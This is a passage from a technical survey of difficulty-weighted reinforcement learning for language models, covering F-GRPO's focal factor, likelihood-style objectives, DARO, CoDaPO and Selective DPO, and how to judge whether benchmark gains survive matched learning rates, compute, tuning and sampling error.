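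The experiments in this section use rewards that a program can check, usually by comparing a final answer with a known solution. None trains on human ratings, so they are indirect evidence about RLHF. F-GRPO needs two fixed reward values, one for right and one for wrong, to define a success rate. A learned reward model gives scores on a continuous scale, so developers would have to choose a threshold or rescale the scores before using F-GRPO.

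Focal weighting would also make reward errors matter more. If the model gives eight wrong answers and the reward model scores one as correct, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65. The focal factor leaves this advantage almost unchanged while shrinking the updates on easier prompts. Mislabelled pairs pose the same danger in preference training, though checking answers automatically makes reward errors less likely.

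### Updates that miss rare correct answers

Plyusov and colleagues motivate the factor with a side effect of sampling small groups. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, usually by algebra but sometimes by a geometric argument. A group may contain several algebraic solutions, some wrong answers and no geometric solution. GRPO then reinforces the algebraic solutions, and the geometric one can become less likely even though it is correct.

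Let τ be the probability that one sample belongs to the rare set of correct answers. The probability that a group updates the model but misses the rare set is

(1−τ)^N − (μ−τ)^N − (1−μ)^N

The first term is the probability that no sample belongs to the rare set. The other two remove the cases that cause no update, when all the answers are correct but common, and when all are wrong. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the formula gives:

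| Group size N | Probability of an update that misses the rare answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45% |
| 4 | 71% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 32 | 19% |

Very small groups often produce no update, and large groups usually include a rare answer. The risk of updating on a group that lacks rare answers is highest at intermediate group sizes (N), which many developers use to save computation.

A missed answer doesn't always lose probability, so Plyusov and colleagues also analyse the size and direction of the change. They use a simplified model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, with probabilities that must add up to 1. A small example shows why they target prompts with high success rates. Suppose a group includes a common correct answer and a wrong one but misses a rare correct answer with a probability of 5%. With rewards of 1 and 0, one update in their model has these effects, in arbitrary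 units:

| Common correct / rare correct / wrong | Change in success rate | Change in the rare answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 45% / 5% / 50% | +0.111 | −0.0010 |
| 75% / 5% / 20% | +0.052 | −0.0073 |

On the easier prompt, the rare answer loses seven times as much probability as on the harder one, while the success rate gains half as much. Shrinking updates on easy prompts therefore protects rare answers while giving up little improvement in the success rate.

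Plyusov and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size. But at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct answers, while very small and very large groups preserved much more of the original spread. A focal factor with γ = 1 reduced the concentration. They caution that the range of harmful group sizes depends on the starting probabilities, so one can't use the simulation to predict the worst N for a language model.

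### The factor on the advantage

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − success rate)^γ

where the success rate is the observed share of correct answers. Suppose N is 8 and γ is 0.5. With two correct answers, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The factor is √0.75, or 0.87, which reduces them to +1.50 and −0.50. With six correct answers, the GRPO advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, and a factor of √0.25, or 0.5, reduces them to +0.29 and −0.87.

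The absolute advantages add up to 6.9 in both groups under GRPO. Under F-GRPO they add up to 6.0 for the harder prompt and 3.5 for the easier one. The factor never exceeds 1, so it favours hard prompts only by shrinking the updates on easier ones more. This also makes the average update smaller, so Plyusov and colleagues ran GRPO with a lower learning rate as a control.

### What each weighting maximises

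Ignoring clipping (GRPO's limit on how far an update can change an answer's probability) and sampling error, one can work out what GRPO maximises for each prompt. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plain reinforcement learning follows the gradient of the expected reward, which is ∇μ. Subtracting the group average from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(μ(1−μ)), changes it to

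∇μ / √(μ(1−μ))

Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that this is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√μ). GRPO therefore maximises the average of that function over prompts, instead of the average success rate.

The focal factor multiplies the gradient by (1−μ)^γ. Training code treats advantages as constants, so there is no second term of the kind that appears when code differentiates the factor in a focal preference loss. The weight on ∇μ becomes

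(1−μ)^(γ − 1/2) / √μ

At γ = 0.5, the focal factor cancels the (1−μ) term that makes GRPO's normalisation favour nearly solved prompts. The remaining weight is 1/√μ, the derivative of 2√μ. The table shows how much each objective rises when a prompt's success rate improves by ten percentage points.

| Weighting | Weight on ∇μ | Objective for each prompt | Gain from 10% to 20% | Gain from 80% to 90% |
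|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expected reward | 1 | μ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GRPO | 1/√(μ(1−μ)) | 2·arcsin(√μ) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | 1/√μ | 2√μ | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| F-GRPO, γ = 1 | √((1−μ)/μ) | arcsin(√μ) + √(μ(1−μ)) | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/μ | log μ | 0.69 | 0.12 |

All of these objectives increase with μ, so a model that solved every prompt every time would maximise all of them. The choice of objective matters when training stops before that point, or when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another.

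Small groups greatly weaken the emphasis on rare successes. Davis and Recht give a formula for the exact average weight at any group size. Each cell in the next table shows the ideal weight followed by the weight with eight samples. The last column uses a practical version of maximum likelihood, described below.

| Success rate μ | GRPO | F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 / 2.6 | 10.0 / 2.4 | 100 / 6.8 |
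| 10% | 3.3 / 2.3 | 3.2 / 2.1 | 10 / 5.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 / 1.9 | 1.4 / 1.3 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 / 2.3 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 1.1 / 1.1 |

With eight samples, F-GRPO gives a prompt with a 10% success rate about twice the weight of a prompt with a 90% success rate, instead of the ideal three times. At a 1% success rate, most groups contain no correct answer, and the actual weight is only a quarter of the ideal.

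### Likelihood-style objectives

The log μ objective emphasises hard prompts more than F-GRPO with γ = 0.5. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is the natural choice because −log μ is the cross-entropy loss with the success rate in place of the predicted probability. Their method, MaxRL, divides the centred reward by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is +7, compared with +2.65 under GRPO. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, use nearly the same rule, dividing by the number of correct answers, to train models to reason in fewer words.

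There is also a link to pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The gradient of log μ equals

∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

so maximising log μ improves results over many attempts as well as over one. Plain reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same expansion. A finite group can't estimate the whole series, and MaxRL's basic estimator with N samples covers the first N terms, so larger groups bring it closer to log μ. Larger groups also bring GRPO closer to its ideal objective, but that objective is still the arcsine.

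Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 16 answers per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks and had higher pass@k than both the starting model and the GRPO model in seven of eight comparisons. The researchers suspect that GRPO's extra weight on very easy prompts contributes to its poor pass@k. The F-GRPO results fit this explanation, since γ = 0.5 removes that extra weight.

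The ExpThink ablation is less clear. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by the number of correct answers instead of the standard deviation raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 77.4% to 82.2% but lowered it on the harder AIME 2024 from 35.4% to 28.8%. Average answer length also fell on all five benchmarks. The reward in both versions penalised long answers, so the results combine the effects of favouring hard prompts and of changing the pressure to be brief.

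Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain μ. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard classification losses, which usually give similar results with enough data. They also question the likelihood argument for log μ when a prompt has many correct answers, because training then doesn't maximise the probability of one observed answer. This objection is weaker for mathematics problems with a single final answer, where μ is the total probability of all the solutions that reach it.

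*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) weights each prompt by its success rate μ raised to a zero or negative power. A power of zero gives plain reinforcement learning, −1 gives maximum likelihood, and −1/2 gives the same 2√μ objective as F-GRPO with γ = 0.5. In this theoretical analysis, the best power depends on the evaluation metric, how easily each prompt's success rate changes, and the noise in the estimate. Noise is a reason to avoid very strong weighting, because a large update on a hard prompt may depend on a single lucky answer.

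### F-GRPO's main results

Plyusov and colleagues trained three models on about 39,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per prompt. They added the factor to GRPO and two variants, DAPO and CISPO. DAPO allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, and CISPO applies its limit to the weight on each token instead of to the whole objective. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks and over three tests of other skills (instruction following, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions). Each cell gives the score without the factor, then with it.

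| Model | Algorithm | γ | Mathematics, pass@1 (%) | Mathematics, pass@256 (%) | Other skills, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 0.5 | 37.3 → 38.6 | 64.1 → 70.3 | 55.9 → 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAPO | 0.5 | 39.4 → 40.5 | 69.3 → 72.5 | 58.4 → 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CISPO | 1 | 39.5 → 39.5 | 73.2 → 76.8 | 59.0 → 65.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 0.5 | 39.9 → 42.7 | 71.1 → 76.0 | 67.9 → 73.6 |
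| Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO | 0.5 | 45.1 → 45.3 | 76.1 → 76.4 | 74.4 → 76.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | CISPO | 0.5 | 45.8 → 46.0 | 75.3 → 79.2 | 76.5 → 80.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | 0.5 | 23.0 → 23.0 | 59.9 → 63.4 | 56.5 → 57.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | DAPO | 1 | 24.3 → 24.8 | 54.2 → 62.3 | 51.3 → 55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | CISPO | 0.5 | 24.1 → 24.5 | 58.0 → 59.7 | 52.5 → 53.0 |

Pass@256 rose in all nine comparisons, by an average of 3.9 points in mathematics and 4.1 on the other tests. Pass@1 in mathematics rose by only 0.7 points on average. In a smaller experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on logic puzzles, the factor also improved both measures.

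It makes sense for pass@256 to move more, because it depends almost entirely on prompts that the model rarely solves. A prompt with a 1% success rate has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, but at 0.1% the chance is only 23%. In contrast, a gain of one percentage point in success rate raises pass@1 by the same amount on any prompt.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the factor prevented nearly all of the drop in mathematics pass@256 that ordinary GRPO caused. The score was 70.5% before reinforcement learning, 64.1% after ordinary GRPO and 70.3% after F-GRPO. Both methods raised pass@1 from 10.9% to more than 37%.

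Plyusov and colleagues tried γ values of 0.5, 1 and 2, and chose one for each combination by its average pass@1 on the reported mathematics benchmarks. The focal versions therefore had three chances to do well on those benchmarks, while the baselines had no matching extra setting to tune. The full results allow a fairer comparison, with the same γ for all nine combinations:

| γ | Average change in mathematics pass@1 (points) | Average change in mathematics pass@256 (points) |
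|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | +0.3 | +2.6 |
| 1 everywhere | −0.3 | +4.2 |
| 2 everywhere | −1.0 | +5.3 |
| Chosen for each combination | +0.7 | +3.9 |

The gain in pass@256 remains without the extra choice, but the gain in pass@1 mostly disappears. A larger γ lowers single-attempt accuracy and raises success over many attempts. Because this trend is steady, the pass@256 result is unlikely to be an accident of a few runs. But the trend doesn't show that favouring hard prompts causes the gain, because a larger γ also makes the average update smaller.

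Fixed sets of rare solutions provide more direct evidence for the proposed mechanism. Before training, Plyusov and colleagues sampled 800 answers from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 256 prompts. For each of the 97 prompts with at least 100 distinct correct answers, they kept the five correct answers to which the model assigned the lowest probability. After training, the F-GRPO model gave these rare answers a higher total probability than the GRPO model did on 89 of the 97 prompts. The rare answers' share of the total probability of all sampled correct answers was also higher with F-GRPO on 77 prompts, so the difference isn't only due to a general rise in the probability of those correct answers.

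Its correct answers were also more varied. They measured further apart in meaning on all six benchmarks, and GPT-5.1 rated their mathematical strategies as more varied on four of them.

### One correct path through a maze

The maze experiment tests a different explanation. Plyusov and colleagues trained a small transformer (about 3 million parameters) to navigate mazes on a 17-by-17 grid. In each maze, only one sequence of moves, the shortest path, counted as correct. Training on a group therefore can't reinforce one correct answer at the expense of another, so the missed-answer problem can't arise within a prompt.

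The factor still helped. The table gives pass@1 on 256 new mazes after 20,000 training steps.

| Group size N | GRPO (%) | F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 (%) | F-GRPO, γ = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.6 | 74.4 | 79.7 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 83.4 | 76.3 |
| 32 | 74.5 | 85.1 | 84.9 |
| 128 | 75.8 | 93.6 | 91.2 |

Pass@256 was rarely more than a percentage point or two above pass@1, so the models had mostly learned either to solve a maze reliably or not to solve it at all. F-GRPO solved more mazes than GRPO. At N = 128, its pass@256 was 96.5% with γ = 0.5, compared with 76.9% for GRPO.

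This result favours the explanation based on the objective. Giving less weight to mazes that the model nearly always solves lets training concentrate on the others. This could also explain part of the gain in mathematics, alongside the protection of rare solutions. Pass@1 improves much more here than with language models, perhaps because the small model trained for longer on a single narrow task.

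### DARO's learned weights

A fixed factor such as F-GRPO's applies the same rule throughout training. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) warn in *DARO* that fixed rules let some difficulty levels dominate at the expense of others. For example, a rule that favours medium prompts could make the model lose the ability to solve easy ones. The fall in pass@1 at γ = 2 would fit this concern.

Their method sorts prompts by the number of correct answers in the group. With eight answers there are seven useful levels, from one correct to seven. Each level has a loss L and a trainable weight w, and the total loss is the sum over levels of

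w·L − log w

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = 1/L. A level with a loss of 0.05 should therefore get four times the weight of a level with a loss of 0.2, so that both contribute equally. This weighting does not inherently favor hard or easy prompts.

But the size of a GRPO loss is a poor guide to how much the model has left to learn. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all the answers had the same length, the loss at every level would be zero just after sampling. In practice, the loss depends largely on how much longer the wrong answers are than the right ones, and Zhou, Ma and colleagues' approximation includes a difference in length. If the right answers were longer, L would be negative and no finite w would be best.

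The training settings also limited how far the weights could move. Their learning rate was 0.001, and each run had 600 updates (300 steps with two updates each). AdamW normally changes a parameter by no more than about its learning rate per update, so each weight could have moved by roughly 0.6 in total. The learned weights may therefore have stayed well short of 1/L.

The table shows the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

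| Starting model | GRPO (%) | DAPO (%) | DARO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.6 | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 48.4 | 50.8 |

DAPO is the closer comparison, because both DAPO and DARO generated answers to extra prompts and dropped groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. DARO scored 0.5 to 2.4 points higher than DAPO. These are single-attempt scores, so they don't show whether learned weights would preserve rare solutions as F-GRPO did.

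### CoDaPO and the middle of the range

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, favour prompts of medium difficulty. Their method, CoDaPO, multiplies the advantage by

c × (1 − 4(d − ½)²)

where d is the share of wrong answers and c is the model's average confidence in the tokens it wrote. The second part equals 4μ(1−μ), with μ as the observed success rate. It is 1 when half of the answers are correct, 0.44 when one or seven of eight are correct, and 0 when the group is all right or all wrong. Combined with GRPO's own normalisation, and leaving confidence aside, the weight on ∇μ is 4√(μ(1−μ)), which is 2.0 at a success rate of 50% and 1.2 at 10% or 90%.

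CoDaPO also changes which prompts the model trains on. From each batch of 16 prompts, it keeps the four with the highest weights, repeats each one four times and generates new answers for a second update. Zhou, Lu and colleagues counted these extra steps towards the total, so all methods had the same number of training steps.

CoDaPO argues that repetition gives the model more chances to find a correct answer to a hard prompt. If the model's success rate on a prompt is 5%, eight samples have a 34% chance of including a correct answer, and another 32 samples raise that to 87%. But a prompt with no correct answer in the first eight samples gets a weight of zero, so CoDaPO normally repeats prompts that the model has already solved at least once.

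Replacing GRPO with CoDaPO raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 13.5% to 15.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, from 39.1% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and from 44.6% to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In an ablation on three benchmarks, GRPO scored 30.4%. Adding CoDaPO's weights raised the score to 31.5%, and also adding its repeated prompts raised it to 32.8%, so weighting accounted for less than half of the gain.

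Another ablation compares rules for difficulty, including F-GRPO's factor with γ = 1. All of the weighted versions in the table also use the confidence term.

| Difficulty factor | Prompts favoured | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | – | 30.4 |
| 1 − μ, as in F-GRPO with γ = 1 | Hard | 31.1 |
| μ | Easy | 31.7 |
| 4(μ − ½)² | Very hard and very easy | 30.2 |
| 4μ(1−μ) | Medium | 32.0 |

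Favouring easy prompts worked slightly better than favouring hard ones. It also did better with each of the three other confidence terms that Zhou, Lu and colleagues tried, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. The exact ranking is uncertain because the differences are small and a version with the same two terms as the best one here scored 31.5% in a separate ablation.

The result is consistent with F-GRPO, whose stronger settings also did little for single-attempt accuracy. It suggests that developers who care mainly about the first answer have little reason to favour the hardest prompts, while those who can sample many answers and check them have more to gain.

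## Do the gains hold up when data, compute and step size are matched?

Plyusov and colleagues reproduced most of F-GRPO's gain in mathematics pass@256 by running GRPO with a lower learning rate and no focal factor. The same change reproduced much less of the gain on other skills. This control covers only one model and one algorithm, but it is the most direct test of whether focal weighting does more than restrain training.

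The evidence for preference losses is less direct. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses, none with a focal factor, over similar ranges of settings. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the four losses that depend on the difference between two responses' scores were within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2. The results indicate how much of a published gain can come from tuning.

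### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison uses the same starting model, prompts and labels for every method. It also matches the number of updates, since a model that trains for longer usually moves further from its starting point, which can lower pass@256. Compute has to be counted separately, because two methods can make the same number of updates while one also trains scoring models or samples extra answers.

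Tuning effort matters because the best of many noisy scores usually overstates a method's true performance. Suppose 24 settings of a method are equally good and their scores differ only by independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On average, the best of the 24 will score about 1.6 points above the true value, and the best of three about 0.7 points above it. Running a baseline once at a borrowed setting doesn't inflate its score in this way. In practice, settings are tested on the same benchmark prompts, so their errors are less independent and the inflation is smaller, but a wider search also finds settings that really are better.

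A fair comparison should also match the average update size and run each method with several training seeds, both of which are harder to do. If the update sizes differ, the comparison also tests the learning rate. Several seeds are needed because each one changes the order of the data and, in reinforcement learning, the answers that the model samples. The Skywork reward-model comparison lacked repeated runs, and FocalPO's Llama comparison relied on downloaded baselines.

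### How a focal factor changes the step size

F-GRPO's factor never exceeds 1, so it shrinks the average update as well as redistributing it. Let g be the factor for one prompt, ḡ its average over a batch and η the learning rate. One step of plain gradient descent is then

η × average of (g × gradient) = (η × ḡ) × average of ((g/ḡ) × gradient)

The right-hand side is ordinary training with the learning rate reduced from η to ηḡ and each prompt given a relative weight g/ḡ, which averages 1. Only the relative weights depend on which prompts are difficult.

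Plyusov and colleagues estimated the first change so that they could test it alone. At a success rate of μ, the average size of a GRPO advantage is proportional to √(μ(1−μ)), and F-GRPO multiplies it by (1−μ)^γ. They averaged both expressions over success rates from 0 to 1, treating every rate as equally common, and took the ratio:

multiplier = (4/√π) × Γ(γ + 3/2) / Γ(γ + 3)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The multiplier is 0.68 for γ = 0.5, 0.50 for γ = 1 and 0.31 for γ = 2. GRPO's learning rate was therefore lowered from 1×10⁻⁶ to 6.8×10⁻⁷ to match F-GRPO at γ = 0.5.

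This match was calculated by assuming that success rates are spread evenly, which real ones are not. If the model solved every prompt 90% of the time, the multiplier would be 0.32, and at 10% it would be 0.95. The multiplier also falls as the model improves, so in plain gradient descent the focal factor would act like a declining learning rate, whereas the control used a constant one.

The optimiser further complicates the match because both methods used AdamW, which divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If a factor shrinks every gradient by 32%, that average shrinks too, and the step stays almost the same size. Lowering the learning rate does shrink the step, so F-GRPO may have taken larger steps than the control meant to match it.

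A better control would match how far the two models moved from the starting model. Plyusov and colleagues report one measure of this for other runs, based on 1,263 correct answers to which the starting model gave low probability. Training made these answers even less likely, raising their average loss per token by 0.68 with GRPO and 0.46 with F-GRPO. Measuring the same increase for the run with the lower learning rate would show whether the control also moved less than ordinary GRPO.

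### F-GRPO against a lower learning rate

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the same tests as in the previous section. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@256, both in per cent.

| Training method | Answers per prompt | Mathematics | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 10.9 / 70.5 | 9.3 / 70.7 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 / 64.1 | 17.1 / 55.9 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8 / 69.2 | 16.4 / 57.9 |
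| F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | 8 | 38.6 / 70.3 | 19.2 / 63.3 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 8 | 37.8 / 69.5 | 18.7 / 59.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 8 | 37.2 / 72.0 | 19.4 / 60.0 |
| Rewarding the Unlikely | 8 | 37.1 / 69.1 | 18.1 / 61.7 |
| DARO | 8 | 37.3 / 69.4 | 18.8 / 63.3 |
| Differential smoothing | 8 | 37.7 / 73.8 | 17.9 / 68.3 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 / 75.0 | 18.0 / 67.3 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 / 70.1 | 17.7 / 61.7 |

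In mathematics, F-GRPO raised pass@256 by 6.2 points, and the lower learning rate alone raised it by 5.1. The remaining 1.1-point difference is too small to attribute confidently to the weighting. F-GRPO scored 8.1 points higher than the control on AIME 2025 but 4.8 points lower on AIME 2024. Each contest has only 30 problems, so solving two more on either one would raise the six-benchmark average by 1.1 points.

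The lower learning rate reproduced less of the gain in mathematics pass@1, 0.5 of the 1.3 points. That gain also depended on γ. F-GRPO scored 38.6% at γ = 0.5 but fell below ordinary GRPO at γ = 1 (37.2%) and γ = 2 (36.1%).

On other skills, F-GRPO's focal factor did clearly better than the control, which used a lower learning rate. F-GRPO raised pass@256 by 7.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the control. It also raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, while the control reduced it by 0.7.

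Half of F-GRPO's gain in pass@256 on other skills came from GPQA Diamond, the science test, where pass@256 rose from 46.2% to 57.3%. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random will almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 256 attempts. The untrained model scored 93.8% on this test despite a pass@1 of 4.2%. A higher pass@256 on GPQA can therefore mean more varied guessing instead of more knowledge. With GPQA excluded, F-GRPO still beat the control by 6.4 points on instruction following and 1.6 on logic puzzles.

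Stronger weighting barely raised this model's pass@256 in mathematics, which was 70.3% at γ = 0.5, 70.4% at γ = 1 and 70.7% at γ = 2, even though the calculated multiplier fell by more than half. If smaller steps explained the whole effect, stronger weighting should have preserved more of the starting model's pass@256. AdamW could have cancelled the reduction in the multiplier, or F-GRPO may already have recovered nearly all of the lost pass@256, as the starting model scored 70.5%.

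The control shows that shorter steps are enough to produce most of the mathematics gain in pass@256. But F-GRPO may not work by shortening steps, since two different changes can protect the same rare answers.

### Regularisation and group size

The entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its predictions spread out, and the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the starting model. Both raised mathematics pass@256 by more than five points. The KL penalty scored higher than F-GRPO on pass@256 (72.0% against 70.3%) but lower on pass@1, and it also requires running a reference model.

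Differential smoothing adjusts the rewards of correct and incorrect answers to keep solutions varied. Among methods using eight answers per prompt, it had the highest pass@256 on both mathematics and other skills, while F-GRPO had the highest pass@1 on mathematics. The better choice depends on how many attempts the user can make and check.

With groups of eight answers, all seven modifications of GRPO reached at least 69% on mathematics pass@256, compared with 64.1% for the unmodified version. Ordinary GRPO may suppress rare solutions so readily at this group size that almost any restraint helps. Alternatively, the baseline run may have been unusually poor, which would have inflated every method's gain. Repeating the baseline run a few times would distinguish between these explanations.

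The table also contains an outside test of DARO, whose developers reported higher single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) than GRPO. In this re-run, both methods scored 37.3% on mathematics pass@1, while DARO's pass@256 was 5.3 points higher. The starting model, training data and group-filtering rules differed from those in the original experiments, so the re-run doesn't refute the original results.

With eight answers per prompt, F-GRPO matched the pass@256 of GRPO with 32, using a quarter of the samples, though GRPO's mathematics pass@1 was 0.6 points higher. Developers who want high pass@256 can use even fewer samples. GRPO with only two answers per prompt reached a pass@256 of 75.0% in mathematics and 67.3% on other skills, both well above F-GRPO, but its mathematics pass@1 was 2.4 points lower. Its models had also changed least from their starting point, and their loss on rare correct answers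 rose by only 0.19.

### What the significance tests cover

Plyusov and colleagues tested significance over evaluation samples, not over training seeds. They generated 1,024 answers to each problem with each trained model, drew 256 of them and compared the two models' scores. They repeated this 50,000 times, drawing from the same answers, and called a difference significant if the middle 95% of the score differences excluded zero.

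This procedure shows whether the same two trained models would differ again if they produced new answers to the same problems. A new training run or a new set of problems could give a different result. The error from the choice of problems is large here because several of the benchmarks are small. Treating the problems as random draws gives the average mathematics pass@256 a standard error of roughly two points. Because both models are tested on the same problems, the error on the difference between them is smaller than it would be if their errors were independent.

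The choice of checkpoint may also have affected pass@256. The researchers saved the model after each of ten passes through the data and picked the baseline checkpoint with the best average mathematics pass@1. They then chose the best F-GRPO checkpoint that had used no more compute. This rule prevents F-GRPO from benefiting from longer training, but it could favour F-GRPO on pass@256 if its chosen checkpoint came earlier, when the model had had less time to lose rare solutions. Comparing the methods after equal numbers of updates would remove this possibility.

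The comparison also tuned the methods unequally. It tried three values of γ for F-GRPO, two coefficients each for the entropy bonus and the KL penalty, and one value for the lower-learning-rate control. A small search around 6.8×10⁻⁷ would have made that control stronger.

### The cost of measuring difficulty

FocalPO and F-GRPO add almost no computation, but Selective DPO adds more because it must select half of the pairs before training its final model on them. Counting only that final training run understates the computation Selective DPO needs relative to DPO.

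If one pass through the full dataset counts as one unit of training, ordinary DPO takes one unit and Selective DPO takes 3.5. Selective DPO first trains six scoring models on half of the data each, which takes three units, and its final run takes another half unit.

Scoring adds to this because three models must evaluate every pair. A training step takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass, and DPO also runs its frozen reference model on each pair. If the reference model runs again each time, Selective DPO needs about five times the compute of DPO. Storing and reusing the reference probabilities lowers the ratio to about 3.6. The total compute is still modest. Gao and colleagues estimate that reproducing Selective DPO on a 7B model takes eight hours on a single H100 processor, or the equivalent spread over several.

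The same budget would allow three or four extra DPO runs with different learning rates or values of β. Those runs are the fair comparison for a developer with one dataset and one model. Someone who trains many models on the same data could reuse the ranking, though it may work less well for models other than the one that produced it.

Gao and colleagues controlled the amount of training better in their early experiments than in their benchmark table. In the early experiments, they tracked each model's score throughout training, so readers can compare ordinary DPO with the easy-pair version after the same number of pairs. For the benchmark table, they took DPO's scores from *SimPO* and searched over five learning rates for Selective DPO. The DPO baseline was also tuned, but in another group's code.

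The table also shows that an unrelated training choice can affect Selective DPO's results. One version updated all of the model's parameters, while another used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. For Llama-3-8B, switching from full training to LoRA lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.3% to 18.3% raw, and from 24.9% to 21.1% when controlled for length. The length-controlled lead over the borrowed DPO baseline therefore shrinks from 6.7 points to 2.9.

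### How large a benchmark difference has to be

If a model wins a share s of n independent questions, the standard error of its score is √(s(1−s)/n). AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the standard error is 1.5 points at a win rate of 25% and 1.8 points at 50%. Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.3 points for raw win rates near 25%, slightly below the formula's value, and about 0.8 points for length-controlled rates. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, and the formula gives 1.8 points at a score of 20%. The intervals Gorbatovski and colleagues report correspond to a standard error of about 1.0 point, partly because the benchmark has each answer judged twice, the second time with the order reversed.

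RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories of very different sizes, but its average weights the categories equally. At the accuracy of the Skywork models, the standard error is about 0.5 points for the average and 1.3 points for the Chat Hard category, which has 456 pairs.

For two models with independent errors, a difference must exceed about 2.8 standard errors of a single score to be significant at the usual 5% level:

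| Benchmark | Standard error of one score (points) | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.3 to 1.8 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.8 to 1.4 | 2.2 to 3.9 |
| Arena-Hard, near 20% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| RewardBench average, near 94% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| RewardBench Chat Hard, near 91% | 1.3 | 3.6 |

The next table applies these thresholds to results from earlier sections.

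| Comparison | Benchmark | Difference (points) | Beyond sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal and ordinary reward-model loss, Skywork | RewardBench average | −0.2 | No |
| FocalPO and DPO, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +6.5 | Yes |
| FocalPO and SimPO, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +1.0 | No |
| Selective DPO and DPO, original experiments | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +12.0, +6.7 | Yes |
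| Uni-DPO and DPO, base and instruction-tuned Llama | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +8.3, +3.5 | First only |
| Uni-DPO with and without its focal part | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +1.7, +3.0 | No |
| Uni-DPO with and without its focal part | Arena-Hard | +2.5, +0.3 | No |
| AMaPO and SimPO, four starting models | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +1.4 to +4.4 | Largest, but not smallest |

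Most of the clear differences come from comparisons of complete methods, which differ in more than their weighting. When researchers removed only the focal weighting, the change in results was within sampling error.

These thresholds are stricter than necessary because the models being compared answer the same prompts. A difficult prompt tends to lower both scores, so part of the error cancels in the difference. If the correlation between the two models' results is ρ, the standard error of the difference is √(2(1−ρ)) times that of one score. At ρ = 0.5, a threshold of 3.9 points falls to about 2.7, and the 3.0-point contribution of Uni-DPO's focal part would exceed it. Calculating ρ requires the results for each prompt, which papers seldom report with their averages.

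Some differences would not be statistically significant even under a paired test. Skywork's focal reward model scored 1.5 points lower than the ordinary one on RewardBench's Chat category, a difference of about five of the 358 pairs. Even if the models disagreed on only those five pairs, and the ordinary model was right on all of them, a split that one-sided would happen by chance one time in 16.

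FocalPO's lead over DPO is larger than the sampling error, but it remains in doubt because a test for sampling error doesn't account for differences in training seeds or tuning.

### Eight preference losses under similar tuning

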